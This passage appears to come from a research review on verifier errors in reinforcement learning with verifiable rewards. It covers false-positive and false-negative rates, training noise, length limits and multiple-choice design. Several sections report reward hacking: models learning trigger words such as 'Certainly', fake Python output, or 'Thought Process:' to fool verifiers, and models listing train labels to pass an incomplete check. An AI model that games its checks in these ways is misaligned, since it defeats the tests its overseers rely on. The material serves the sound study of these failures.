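A verifier can reward a rollout that didn't solve the task because it misjudges the answer, for example by accepting 10,001 when the right answer is 10,000. More accurate judging would prevent that error. But a verifier that makes no mistakes in what it checks can still reward such a rollout if the check leaves out part of the task. In the train puzzles that Helff and colleagues studied, a verifier can confirm that every train has the right label without checking that the model found a rule, so a model can pass by just listing the labels, however accurately the verifier judges them.

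### How often verifiers misjudge answers

Rule-based verifiers use fixed rules to compare the final answer with the reference. They seldom accept a wrong answer, but they often reject a right one (a false negative) when it is in an unexpected form, such as 180 minutes instead of 3 hours. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng et al., 2025) tested three of these verifiers on four mathematics datasets. Over 99% of the answers they accepted were right, but they accepted only about 86% of the right answers on average. On general science questions, one of them accepted 47% of the right answers.

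Which answers pass depends heavily on the verification software. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, rewrote reference answers in mathematically identical forms and gave them to four widely used verifiers. The best accepted 95.2% of the rewrites and the worst 53.8%. One verifier also accepted every answer that was off by one when the reference was 10,000 or more, because it allows an error proportional to the size of the number.

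Model-based verifiers use a language model to judge whether two answers agree. They are better at handling answers in unusual forms, but many of them accept more wrong answers. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) compared several verifiers on 750 responses to problems whose answers are hard to check. The last two rows show a reward model, which scores each response and accepts those above a threshold.

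| Verifier | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| math_reward (rules) | 10.1% | 0.3% |
| math_verify, verl version (rules) | 68.4% | 0.0% |
| Math-Verify library (rules) | 38.6% | 1.6% |
| general-verifier (trained language model) | 49.5% | 6.3% |
| AceMath-7B-RM, threshold 1 | 91.7% | 46.4% |
| AceMath-7B-RM, threshold 7 | 62.4% | 18.1% |

About half of the responses in this test were correct, as were 89% of the responses that general-verifier accepted. If the verifier had the same error rates on a task that a model gets right 5% of the time, 71% of the rewards would go to wrong answers.

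These tendencies have exceptions. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites another test in which AceMath-7B-RM accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers and rejected 39.2% of right ones. The wrong answers in that test were artificial corruptions, which may have been easier to spot. Unit tests are fixed rules too, yet they tend to accept wrong programs because they try only a few inputs. Gupta and Joshi conclude that whether a verifier leans towards accepting wrong answers or rejecting right ones depends more on what it checks and who built it than on whether it uses rules or a model.

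*VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), one of two unrelated verifier benchmarks with that name, contains 2,000 human-labeled responses, half of them correct. Math-Verify judged 67.0% of the responses correctly, and the language model gpt-oss-120b judged 95.9% correctly. Math-Verify did little better than chance on multiple-choice and text answers, which it wasn't designed for.

Yan and colleagues also built a harder set of 1,000 responses on which five strong models had disagreed. On this set, Math-Verify scored 76.0% and gpt-oss-120b scored 87.9%. But 709 of the responses were wrong, so a verifier that rejected everything would have scored 70.9%. Llama-3.3-70B scored 54.7%, but it was one of the five models used to select the responses, which probably made the set unusually hard for it.

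*VerifyBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested verifiers on about 4,000 university-level and competition questions in mathematics and the sciences. In one setting, a specially trained verifier judged 83% of the mathematics responses correctly but accepted only 54% of the correct responses. A general-purpose model accepted 92% of the correct responses but was less accurate overall, at 78%.

Such tests use a fixed set of responses, but a model's responses change during training. Gupta and Joshi describe a verifier without reference answers that caught 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a strong one. It rejected 0.6% of right answers to the easiest quarter of problems and 49% of right answers to the hardest quarter. If verifiers in training behave similarly, a difficulty filter will select some tasks whose pass rates are low partly because the verifier rejects right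 answers.

### What random errors do to training

Random errors are the easiest kind to analyse. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, start from the rewards that a verifier gives on average. A right answer earns a reward with the probability that the verifier accepts right answers, and a wrong answer with the probability that it accepts wrong ones. The difference is

J = (share of right answers accepted) − (share of wrong answers accepted)

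GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, σ, so a right answer's average advantage exceeds a wrong answer's by J/σ. If p is the chance that the model answers wrongly and η is the learning rate, then p changes at the rate

dp/dt = −η × (J/σ) × p²(1 − p)²

When J is positive, wrong answers become rarer, and noise only slows learning. When J is zero, the model drifts without learning, and when J is negative, the model gets worse. Rad and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on Python problems with artificial errors, and its accuracy on new problems followed the same pattern.

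False positives did more damage than false negatives in these experiments. At J = 0.3, the model ended at 16.0% when most errors were false negatives and at 14.6% when most were false positives, compared with 20.8% without errors. The formula might explain this result on hard tasks. For a model that is right 5% of the time, J/σ is 0.94 if the verifier accepts 40% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. If it accepts 90% and 60%, J is still 0.3, but J/σ falls to 0.62 because the many undeserved rewards raise σ. For a model that is right 95% of the time, the two values swap.

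Some experiments suggest that training tolerates a lot of noise in the rewards. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on Python problems and added noise to the rewards of whole groups of rollouts. The model's average score stayed within 1 percentage point of clean training with up to 20% noise, and within about 2 points at 30%, though the confidence intervals allow larger losses. Lv and colleagues, as summarised by Gupta and Joshi, flipped the rewards on 40% of questions. Their Qwen model still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without noise, but a Llama model collapsed at 30% noise.

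Noise on individual rollouts seems to do more harm than noise that flips a whole group's rewards together. According to Gupta and Joshi, flipping 10% of individual rewards in the experiments by Plesner and colleagues lowered scores by 3.0 to 4.7 points. One possible reason is that when every rollout in a group fails, flipping all the rewards leaves them equal and so has no effect, but flipping just one gives that failed rollout a large advantage.

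*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that random flips are unrealistic because a real verifier is usually a fixed program that makes the same mistake every time. Its experiments used wrong reference answers taken from the model's own mistakes. Gupta and Joshi report that average scores on five mathematics benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the references were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were. Methods that correct the update for a known error rate didn't help, even when given the true rate.

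The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest, since one studied mostly random errors and the other mostly repeated ones. Both may also underestimate the harm from these errors, because some benchmarks can hide the damage done by bad rewards. Of the 46 surveyed studies that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, and some Qwen models improve on MATH-500 even with random rewards, probably because they have memorised many of its problems.

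The effect of verifier errors also depends on the training algorithm. Gupta and Joshi cite experiments without GRPO's usual cap on each update, in which random flips lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* tested a verifier that judged ten features of each rollout and got each one wrong 15% of the time, which corrupted about 80% of rollouts. The paper reports a larger contrast, with the true reward, supplied by an exact checker, ending at 0.678 with the cap and 0.083 without it. Verifiers that scored rollouts too high or too low but ranked them almost correctly did no measurable harm, since GRPO mainly uses the ranking within a group.

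False negatives can still do lasting harm. Huang and colleagues had a small language model recheck every answer that the rules rejected. This raised average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks from 55.0% to 57.3%, and training for longer with the rules alone didn't close the gap. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) found that a strong model-based verifier matters most when answers are hard to check. On competition problems with numerical answers, rules probably work about as well.

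### Errors that a model can learn to cause

Random errors are equally likely whatever the response, so a model can't learn to cause them. Systematic errors depend on something in the response, such as its format or a particular word. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) added both kinds of error to an otherwise perfect verifier. It trained a Qwen model and an OLMo model on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Both models started at about 20% accuracy, and OLMo reached 85.6% with the perfect verifier.

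| Error in the verifier | What the models learned to do | Effect on true accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| random mistakes | nothing unusual | slower improvement |
| rejects right answers in a common format | avoid the format | slower improvement |
| rejects right answers in English | answer in Chinese (Qwen) or confuse the language detector (OLMo) | much slower improvement |
| accepts wrong answers close to the right one | give approximate answers | levels off early |
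| accepts anything containing "Certainly" | start with "Certainly", then mostly calculate properly | levels off at 64.3% (OLMo) |
| accepts anything containing "python" | write Python-like code and make up its output | falls to 0.6% (OLMo) |

The two words have different effects because the models do different things when they use them. For each trigger, Egashira and colleagues calculate a conditional advantage, the average advantage the perfect verifier would give to responses with the trigger. It is negative if those responses are less accurate than the rest. Common triggers with a negative value led to collapse, because training rewarded a bad way of answering. Triggers with a positive value usually spread and made accuracy level off. Rare triggers with a negative value mostly died out.

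A verifier's error rate before training is therefore a poor predictor of how training will turn out. When Egashira and colleagues narrowed the range of accepted near misses to answers on one side of the correct one, the verifier made fewer errors at first, but the models' final accuracy was lower. The one-sided range probably taught the models to overestimate or underestimate. Using the perfect verifier at every tenth step was enough to prevent an early plateau. Preventing a collapse required using it at every second step, and even then the models usually kept the trigger.

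Real verifiers have such weaknesses. Gupta and Joshi cite a language-model judge that tended to accept responses that opened with a reasoning-like phrase. After training against it, 94% of the model's outputs consisted of "Thought Process:". In another experiment by Huang and colleagues, training a small verifier on labelled examples made it more accurate on a fixed test, but the model then learned to exploit it, and the model's benchmark accuracy peaked at 55.6%, lower than with the verifier before this training. Verifiers that wrote out their reasoning were easy to fool with empty or garbled text, while one that gave only a verdict was much harder to fool.

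A model that judges its own work can also raise its reward by becoming a more lenient judge. In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) trained a model to follow instructions using its own judgments as the reward. Its score on a rule-checked test fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 steps. They reduced the problem by also training the model to judge labelled examples correctly and penalising it for approving too much.

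However, models can't exploit every repeated false positive. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied training on Python problems whose original tests miss some errors. Gupta and Joshi report that the faulty tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points but changed accuracy on new problems by only 0.20, and that false positives didn't become more common over 800 steps. The programs that wrongly passed probably shared few patterns that the model could learn.

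### Combining rules with a reward model

Tao and colleagues propose HERO, a reward that relies on rules to separate right from wrong and on a reward model for finer distinctions. HERO first splits the rollouts for a task into those that the rules accept and those that they reject. It then rescales the reward model's scores within each set to a number x between 0 and 1, and assigns

reward if rejected = −α + 2αx

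reward if accepted = (1 − β) + 2βx

With α and β both at 0.05, rollouts the verifier rejects get rewards between −0.05 and 0.05, and those it accepts get between 0.95 and 1.05. The reward model can't lift a rejected rollout above an accepted one, but it can rank the rollouts in a group where all of them failed, which would otherwise provide no training signal. HERO also gives up to twice the normal weight to tasks on which the reward model's scores vary widely.

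Tao and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with each kind of reward. Each cell gives the model's average accuracy on tests with easily checked answers, then on tests with hard-to-check answers. Before reinforcement learning, the averages were 48.2 and 47.1.

| Training problems | Rules only | Reward model only | HERO |
|---|---|---|---|
| easy to check | 58.3 / 57.1 | 56.4 / 54.6 | 62.0 / 66.3 |
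| hard to check | 47.4 / 54.2 | 55.1 / 53.7 | 56.8 / 56.5 |
| both | 56.1 / 58.9 | 55.1 / 54.0 | 58.8 / 64.1 |

HERO scored highest in every row. The results also support filtering for checkability, because each reward worked better when the training problems were easy to check, even on tests whose answers are hard to check. This pattern didn't fully hold for a second model, where HERO and the reward model alone did slightly better on those tests after training on problems that were hard to check.

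HERO has a weakness on tasks that the model never solves. If GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation as usual, tiny differences in reward between the rejected rollouts become full-sized advantages, and the reward model's scores alone determine which rollouts are reinforced. The experiments measured only answer accuracy, so they don't show whether this encourages shortcuts.

### When the check is right but incomplete

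In a minimal version of the train puzzles, train 0 has a red car and travels east, and train 1 has a blue car and travels west. The rule "a train is eastbound if it has a red car" labels both correctly, but so does "train 0 is eastbound". People can write the same rule in many ways, so comparing the model's rule with a reference wouldn't work well, and the usual check only tests whether the rule gives the right labels.

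Helff and colleagues detect the shortcut with isomorphic perturbation testing, which checks the same output twice. The first check uses the original puzzle. Before the second, the program renames every train and car but keeps their colours and other properties, so train 0 might become t1. The red-car rule still works, but "train 0 is eastbound" now refers to a train that doesn't exist. An output that passes the original check and fails the renamed one is a shortcut. The test needs only the model's output, so it also works on commercial models whose internal workings and reasoning are secret.

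A model can also write a list that looks like a rule. GPT-5 once wrote one that in effect classified a train as eastbound if it had car 0_1 or another car from a list of names.

Helff and colleagues gave each model 1,000 puzzles across 20 levels of complexity. Across all models, they found 40 shortcuts at levels 1 to 10 and 458 at levels 11 to 20. For GPT-5-mini, the number rose from 0 at low reasoning effort to 32 at medium and 84 at high. (The rows of their detailed table add up to 41, 459 and 83 instead of 40, 458 and 84.) The smallest model, GPT-5-nano, accounts for 368 of the 500 shortcuts, but the other models' shortcuts also increase with complexity, from 4 at the lower ten levels to 128 at the upper ten.

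Their accuracy figures make it possible to estimate what share of the outputs that pass the original check are shortcuts.

| Model | Levels 1–5 | Levels 6–10 | Levels 11–15 | Levels 16–20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0% | 0% | 2% | 1% |
| GPT-5-mini, medium effort | 0% | 0% | 10% | 24% |
| GPT-5-mini, high effort | 0% | under 1% | 11% | 35% |
| GPT-5-nano | 0% | 17% | 83% | 96% |

For GPT-5-nano, almost every accepted output on the hardest puzzles was a shortcut. It found a real rule for only 3% of these puzzles, while listing trains passes the verifier at any difficulty level. This fits the argument against hard tasks for cases where a shortcut stays easy as the task gets harder. But difficulty alone doesn't produce shortcuts. GPT-5-mini at low effort solved only 8% of the hardest puzzles and GPT-4o 1%, and neither took any shortcuts. With more effort, GPT-5-mini also found more real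 solutions, and its accuracy on the hardest puzzles rose from 8% to 44%.

Helff and colleagues found shortcuts only in models trained by RLVR, and none in the GPT-4 models or the Ministral family. The comparison isn't controlled, because the model families also differ in size, training data and general ability. The researchers also had to presume how OpenAI trained its models. The Ministral models wrote valid logic in only about half of their outputs, so they had fewer chances to pass either check.

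Helff and colleagues' statements about Olmo 3, an open family of models, seem to conflict. In the main text they list Olmo 3 among the models that consistently take shortcuts, but in the appendix they report none for the versions with 7 and 32 billion parameters. Only Olmo 3.1, which had longer RLVR training, took any shortcuts, 13 in 1,000 puzzles. They may be using "Olmo 3" in the main text for the whole family, but two of the three Olmo models took no shortcuts, so RLVR doesn't always lead to this behavior. They attribute the 13 shortcuts to the longer training, but Olmo 3.1 also solved fewer of the easiest puzzles than its predecessor (81% against 99%), so the two models may differ in other ways.

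The controlled training experiment, in which only the verifier differed, is much stronger evidence. The researchers trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model for about 500 steps and scored each with both the original check and the renamed puzzles, on a scale up to 10. For the copy trained with the original check, the two scores rose together until about step 250. Its score on the original check then kept rising while its score on the renamed puzzles stalled, and they ended about 3.5 points apart. For the copy trained with renamed puzzles, the gap stayed near zero. This is only one pair of runs, but it shows that an incomplete check can cause the shortcut.

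### Exact checks and superficial methods

Renaming works because the shortcut is visible in the output. When a task requires only an answer, a shortcut and a sound method can produce the same output. *Limits of Generalization in RLVR* examines two such tasks, using datasets in which each problem has a single best solution. The first is activity scheduling, where the goal is to find the largest set of activities that don't overlap. The second is finding the longest increasing subsequence, which in the list 2, 9, 4, 7 is 2, 4, 7.

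A program can check these solutions exactly, and because each problem has only one best solution, the verifier can't reject an equally good alternative. Even so, RLVR often improved the models' scores under several reward designs by reinforcing superficial heuristics instead of teaching new strategies. In the subsequence task, this can happen when the reward depends only on the length. The longest increasing subsequence in a short list of random numbers usually has one of a few lengths, so a model can learn to estimate the length without finding the subsequence.

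Requiring the full subsequence or schedule would rule out such estimates, but a heuristic can also produce a complete solution. Suppose a model always takes the next activity to start. With activities from 9 to 10, 9:30 to 10:30 and 10 to 11, it picks the first and the last, which is the best schedule. With activities from 9 to 12, 10 to 11 and 11 to 12, it picks only the first and misses the better schedule of the other two. If a dataset has few cases like the second, the heuristic would earn reward nearly as often as a proper method, even with an exact check.

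### What a stricter check can and can't do

A stricter check works best when it covers everything the designers want. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) describes training a model to find counterexamples in algebra and number theory, with a separate checking program for each theorem. One of the researchers examined 177 of the model's outputs, including 101 that the programs had accepted, and found no reward hacking and no mistakes caused by a faulty program. With a sample of 101, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%, but the task also leaves little room for shortcuts, because a valid counterexample is valid even if the model guessed it.

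If the designers also care how a model reaches its answer, a stricter check of the output can block only the shortcuts they anticipate. Renaming the trains defeats a rule that lists the eastbound trains by name, but not one that lists their descriptions, such as "a train is eastbound if it has a short red car with two loads, or a long blue car with an open roof". Such a list could describe each eastbound train separately and still pass. Testing the rule on new trains would catch many of these lists. In mathematics, even a proof checker verifies only the formal statement it is given, which may not match the intended problem.

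The reward alone doesn't show developers which shortcuts they have missed. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves that what developers can observe during RLVR is in general not enough to detect the errors that a verifier accepts, or to guarantee fewer errors without losing correct responses. The paper proposes auditing some of the responses separately and using the results to correct the training. In its experiments, this reduced the accepted errors and made correct responses more common.

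Developers can also have a model judge each step of the reasoning, but that judge can make mistakes too. Gupta and Joshi cite a model trained against such a judge. When the researchers rephrased its responses, 43% of the reward it had gained disappeared.

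## What do limits on the length of answers and of reasoning do?

A limit on the length of the final answer, such as ten words, makes checking easier but tends to favour guessable answers. A limit on the whole response, such as 16,000 tokens, caps the compute used by each rollout, but it can also cause sound reasoning to be marked as a failure because it was cut off before the answer.

### Short final answers

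In *Nemotron-CrossThink*, Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025) trained models on questions from law, science and the humanities as well as mathematics. Outside mathematics, they kept an open-ended question only if its reference answer had at most ten words, because their verifier compared text exactly and a long answer can be worded in too many ways for that to work. They didn't train without the limit, so its effect is unknown. The limit can't do much about guessing, since it allows easily guessed answers such as "yes" and "0".

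Akter and colleagues tested two other changes to the answers, using a model with 7 billion parameters and averaging its accuracy over seven benchmarks. Removing the options from multiple-choice questions, so that every training question was open-ended, raised the average from 55.66% to 56.87%. They think this is because the model could no longer earn rewards by picking an option at random. But more than half of the gain came from the two mathematics benchmarks, and the mathematics training problems had no options in either run. Better habits learned on the other questions may have carried over to mathematics, or some of the gain may be noise, since one of those benchmarks has only 40 problems.

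The other test changed what the model had to write when it chose an option. Models that wrote only the label, such as "A", averaged 54.50%, while those that also wrote out the option's text averaged 53.30%. When models wrote out the text, exact matching rejected responses that chose the right option but reworded it. Requiring only the label made the reward more accurate, but it didn't make the question harder to guess.

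### Weak wrong options

The Kimi Team excluded multiple-choice questions, but Guo, Ge and colleagues kept them and studied which features make them easy to exploit. They took ten-option questions from MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and reduced each to the right option and one wrong one. To rank the wrong options, they had a model answer every question eight times. The strongest wrong option was the one the model chose most often, and the weakest was the one it chose least. They then trained models on about 8,000 questions and tested them on other questions with all ten options.

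| Wrong options in training | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| the weakest one | 49.36% | 39.87% |
| a random one | 52.44% | 46.66% |
| the strongest one | 53.22% | 46.98% |
| all nine | 58.61% | 50.07% |

Random guessing is right half the time in each of the first three rows, so the differences between them come from the quality of the wrong option. Using the weakest wrong option lowered scores by 3 to 7 points compared with a randomly chosen one, while using the strongest raised them by less than a point. The experiment is therefore better evidence that obviously wrong options do harm than that tempting ones help.

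Models trained with the weakest options soon answered many questions correctly on every attempt, and their responses became shorter. This fits the idea that they were eliminating the wrong option instead of working out the right one. But these models would also have had less to learn from, because more of their groups of attempts had zero variance in reward.

The number of options in the training questions mattered less than Guo and colleagues expected. They tested each model on questions with two, four, six, eight and ten options and averaged the results. Llama scored 63.1% after training on two-option questions and 65.5% to 66.1% after training on questions with more. Qwen scored 58.9% after training on two-option questions and 57.2% to 59.2% after training on questions with more.

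Matching the number of options in the training and test questions mattered more. A 14-billion-parameter model trained on two-option questions improved from 81.9% to 86.1% on two-option tests, but only from 62.6% to 62.9% on ten-option tests. This may be partly because models learn which labels are common. After two-option training, the smaller models chose A and B too often on ten-option questions, even though the right answers were spread evenly over all ten labels.

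More answer options made the reward more precise. A language model judged 400 pairs of responses, and people checked its verdicts. The share of responses that reached the right option through flawed reasoning fell from 24.1% with two options to 9.5% with ten. Qwen's average accuracy didn't improve, so measuring only accuracy can miss a large change in how often flawed reasoning earns a reward.

### Rewriting or repairing multiple-choice questions

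Guo and colleagues also developed a way to replace weak wrong options. A language model writes a new wrong option, and the model that will be trained tries the question. If it picks the new option more often than the weakest existing wrong option, the new one takes that option's place. They ran seven rounds of this on about 10,000 medical exam questions and compared the result with several ways of making the questions open-ended. The table shows average accuracy on five medical benchmarks.

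| Training questions | Qwen2-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| none (untrained) | 39.39% | 48.63% |
| original multiple-choice | 40.89% | 49.45% |
| options removed | 40.83% | 50.46% |
| options removed, unsuitable questions dropped | 40.89% | 50.91% |
| rewritten by a model as short-answer | 40.36% | 50.49% |
| multiple-choice with improved wrong options | 42.62% | 51.90% |

Guo and colleagues highlight gains of 3.2 and 3.3 points, measured against the untrained models. Compared with ordinary training on the original questions, improving the answer options added 1.7 points for Qwen and 2.5 for Llama. Making the questions open-ended brought no gain for Qwen and 1.0 to 1.5 points for Llama. These results suggest that developers can deal with guessing without discarding multiple-choice questions, and that improving the options may work slightly better than making the questions open-ended.

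The evidence for the size of the advantage is weaker than it looks. Guo and colleagues repeated the comparison with three random seeds, but their scores for ordinary training in that table almost exactly match the untrained models' scores in the main results. The repeats may therefore show only that the method is better than no training. A separate test on law questions included both baselines, and accuracy rose from 68.3% with ordinary training to 71.1% with improved options, but the test had only about 100 questions.

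The improved options also made the reward more precise, cutting the share of responses with a right answer but flawed reasoning from 26.0% to 11.0%. But an option written to be more tempting can turn out to be correct. For 222 of 5,000 questions, the generator wrote at least one option that meant the same as the right answer, such as "thiamine" when the answer was vitamin B1. A language model screened these out, but if it missed any, the verifier would reject a right answer.

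### Why dropping easy tasks lengthens responses

Hard problems usually need longer solutions. Across 3,000 problems examined in *The Halt Vector* (2026), correct answers averaged about 2,300 tokens on easy problems and 7,400 on hard ones. Dropping easy tasks therefore removes many of the tasks on which a short response succeeds. Bounhar, Abdine and colleagues (2025) argue in *Shorter but not Worse* that the model then learns to associate reward with length and writes more even when the extra text is redundant.

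This explanation is missing a step, because GRPO compares rollouts only with others on the same task. Training on tasks with long solutions doesn't reinforce long responses unless the longer rollouts in a group also score higher. That could well happen on hard tasks, where a model that stops early has often missed something.

GRPO's averaging over the tokens in each rollout may also contribute. If a failed rollout has an advantage of −1, each token gets −0.001 in a 1,000-token rollout but only −0.00025 in a 4,000-token one. Training therefore discourages long failures less per token than short ones, and most rollouts on hard tasks fail.

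*How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect overlong reasoning. It assumes that a solution needs a certain number of successful steps and that the reward depends only on whether the model completes them. Extra steps can then only help, so the reward never favors stopping before the response limit. This simple account leaves out that further reasoning can also lead a real model to replace a right answer with a wrong one.

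Bounhar and colleagues tried to keep responses from getting longer by keeping moderately easy problems and giving them extra weight. They used Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, a 4-billion-parameter model that already wrote long solutions, and limited responses to 16,000 tokens. In the first stage of training, they dropped only the problems that the model solved in all 16 attempts. In the second, they trained it on harder problems in order of increasing difficulty. They tested all versions with a limit of 42,000 tokens.

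| | Before | After stage 1 | After stage 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average response length (tokens) | 11,491 | 6,270 | 5,712 |
| Accuracy on AIME 2025 | 73.3% | 60.0% | 70.0% |
| Accuracy on Omni-MATH-Hard | 4.6% | 35.8% | 47.4% |
| Average accuracy on six benchmarks | 61.7% | 63.9% | 68.6% |

Responses ended up about half as long, and average accuracy rose by almost 7 points. All of that rise came from Omni-MATH-Hard, a set of olympiad problems. On the other benchmarks, the average was 73.1% before training, 69.6% after the first stage and 72.8% after the second. The original model scored 4.6% on the olympiad problems, but its responses there averaged nearly 30,000 tokens and a smaller model scored 35.3%, so the low score probably reflects unfinished solutions more than a lack of ability.

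The results show that this model could write much less with little loss of accuracy, but not that the easy problems were responsible, because Bounhar and colleagues didn't train a comparison model without the easy problems. The 16,000-token limit alone could have shortened the responses. It cut off more than 15% of rollouts at the start of training, and a model earns more reward if it learns to finish within the limit.

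### Rewarding shorter solutions

The Kimi Team shortens responses more directly, by adding a length reward to the usual reward for a right answer. For each rollout, it calculates

λ = 0.5 − (length − shortest) / (longest − shortest)

where "shortest" and "longest" are the lengths of the shortest and longest rollouts on the same task. A correct rollout gets λ. An incorrect one gets λ if it is negative and 0 otherwise. If all the rollouts are equally long, the length reward is 0.

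Suppose a model writes three correct rollouts of 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 tokens. The longest is 2,000 tokens longer than the shortest, so the length rewards are 0.5 − 0 = +0.5, 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 and 0.5 − 1 = −0.5. If all three had been wrong, the length rewards would have been 0, 0 and −0.5. The team multiplies these rewards by a weight before adding them to the usual reward.

Under the usual reward, three correct rollouts would form a zero-variance group, but the length reward makes such easy tasks useful for teaching brevity. On hard tasks, the length reward can favour shortcuts. If one rollout guesses the right answer after 1,000 tokens and another derives it in 3,000, the guess earns the higher total reward. If every rollout fails, the model learns only to fail in fewer tokens. The team left the length reward out at the start of training because it could slow early learning.

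A penalty that depends on the pass rate reduces this problem. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota, 2026) tests a method called ALP, which penalizes each token in proportion to the model's pass rate on the task. With eight rollouts per task, the penalty per token is eight times as large on a task the model always solves as on one it solves once. Tasks the model never solves get the same penalty as those it solves once, which is the minimum.

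### When the limit cuts off the reasoning

A verifier that checks only the final answer gives no reward to a response that is cut off before the answer, however good its reasoning. If the length limit cuts off every response, training gets no useful signal. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes this happening in a training run on a number puzzle with a 256-token limit. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, about 3% of responses were cut off, and the reward rose to 2.96 out of roughly 3.

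A limit that cuts off only some rollouts can be worse in one respect, because the rollouts that finish may be mostly guesses. Suppose a model tries to work out a hard problem in half of its rollouts and guesses in the other half. Without a limit, the attempts to work it out succeed 40% of the time and the guesses 5%, so about 89% of the rewards go to worked solutions. If a limit cuts off nine out of ten of those attempts but no guesses, the attempts succeed only 4% of the time and earn 44% of the rewards. Guessing should then spread because it succeeds more often.

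The same limit would do little harm on an easy problem with a short solution. A response limit therefore changes which tasks are good for training, and it matters more when a difficulty filter selects tasks with long solutions.

Bounhar and colleagues retried 256 problems that their model had never solved within 16,000 tokens. A limit of 42,000 made some of them solvable, though most still had low pass rates. In other cases, a higher limit hardly matters. Chakma and colleagues raised theirs from 1,024 to 5,120 tokens, which reduced the share of responses cut off from 9.6% to 3.2%. But evaluations under the two limits matched on which problems were hard about as closely as two separate evaluations with the same limit did. Their small model seems to have failed those problems for reasons other than the length limit.

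### Experiments that change the limit

The *Athena-Brain Technical Report* (2026), on a model for controlling robots, provides the most direct test of a limit on response length. The model's developers trained it on the same data with limits of 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000 tokens. The 4,000-token limit made the model substantially worse at complex reasoning, while the 16,000-token limit consistently improved its results and lengthened its responses only moderately. The limit also changed the strength of a separate reward for brevity, so some of the harm may have come from that reward rather than from cutting responses off.

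Zhuang, Su and colleagues (2026) tested a penalty instead of a cutoff in *StartLux-Decision*. Their models choose among listed options and state a probability for each, and the reward measures how much the reasoning improves those probabilities. The penalty subtracts 0.0001 from the reward for every token beyond a set budget. The table shows the results for a 4-billion-parameter model on two tests. The first uses ordinary held-out questions. The second uses pairs of cases that differ in one detail that changes the answer, such as the size of a data export under a company's rules, and the model must get both right.

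| Training | Average reasoning length on ordinary questions (tokens) | Ordinary questions | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| before reinforcement learning | 1,140 | 74.4% | 60.4% |
| budget of 512 tokens | 511 | 74.6% | 52.9% |
| budget of 2,048 tokens | 677 | 74.3% | 59.2% |
| budget of 3,072 tokens | 722 | 74.8% | 59.9% |
| no length penalty | 1,186 | 74.5% | 61.7% |

The tightest budget barely changed accuracy on ordinary questions but lowered it by 7.5 points on the pairs, which often require long calculations. With the 2,048-token budget, accuracy rose by 2.5 points on cases where the model had previously written fewer than 512 tokens and fell by 5.9 points on those where it had written 2,048 to 4,095.

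Neither experiment measured guessing, so they support only part of the argument that tight limits encourage it. The pairs come closest to testing for guessing, because a model that judges a case by its general appearance will tend to give both versions the same answer and fail the pair. But a model that attempts the calculation in fewer tokens and makes a mistake will fail it too.

A limit can also help a model that often fails to finish its reasoning. Before reinforcement learning, Zhuang and colleagues' 9-billion-parameter model finished its reasoning within 4,096 tokens on only 46% of ordinary questions. Training with a 2,048-token budget raised this to 98%, and accuracy on the pairs rose from 53.3% to 61.1%. But the model got worse at cases where it had previously completed a long calculation.

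### Making limits less harmful

One remedy is to leave unfinished responses out of the update. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes how DAPO does this, on the grounds that an unfinished response may contain good reasoning that training shouldn't discourage. A lucky guess can still earn a reward, and its advantage can still be large if the unfinished responses count as failures in the group average.

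The guide also describes a penalty that grows gradually as a response approaches the limit. If the penalty starts at 12,000 tokens and reaches its full size at 16,000, a 14,000-token response gets half of it. *Anti-Length Shift* (2026) describes a method that cuts off only unusually long responses, and only on tasks that the model already solves reliably, where the extra length is probably redundant.

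*Avoiding Overthinking and Underthinking* (2026) proposes checking the model's answer at several points in its reasoning. The model gets extra reward when further reasoning corrects a wrong answer, and loses some when it makes a right answer wrong. But a model that guesses correctly at the first point and keeps its answer is also right at every later point, so this method favours early answers whether or not the model worked them out.

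In *Batched Contextual Reinforcement II*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) found a way to use a short limit without losing the training signal. They gave the model three problems in one prompt with a shared limit of 8,000 tokens, and rewarded each correct answer completed before the limit. Responses can then earn different rewards even if none of them finishes all three problems. This used about 80% fewer tokens per step than training on single problems with a 32,000-token limit.

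An 8-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on the training problems rose from 14% to 51% over 1,000 training steps, while its responses shortened from 6,867 to 5,034 tokens. It averaged 69.7% on nine benchmarks with one problem at a time, compared with 68.8% before training. Yang and colleagues didn't report how accurate the model would have been after training with the longer limit.

Under a shared limit, the model can also earn more reward by abandoning hard problems. For example, more reasoning might raise its chance of solving one problem from 5% to 25% but leave no room for another that it would solve 80% of the time. The expected number of correct answers would fall by 0.6, so the model would do better to guess on the first problem and move on to the second.

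### Is longer reasoning better reasoning?

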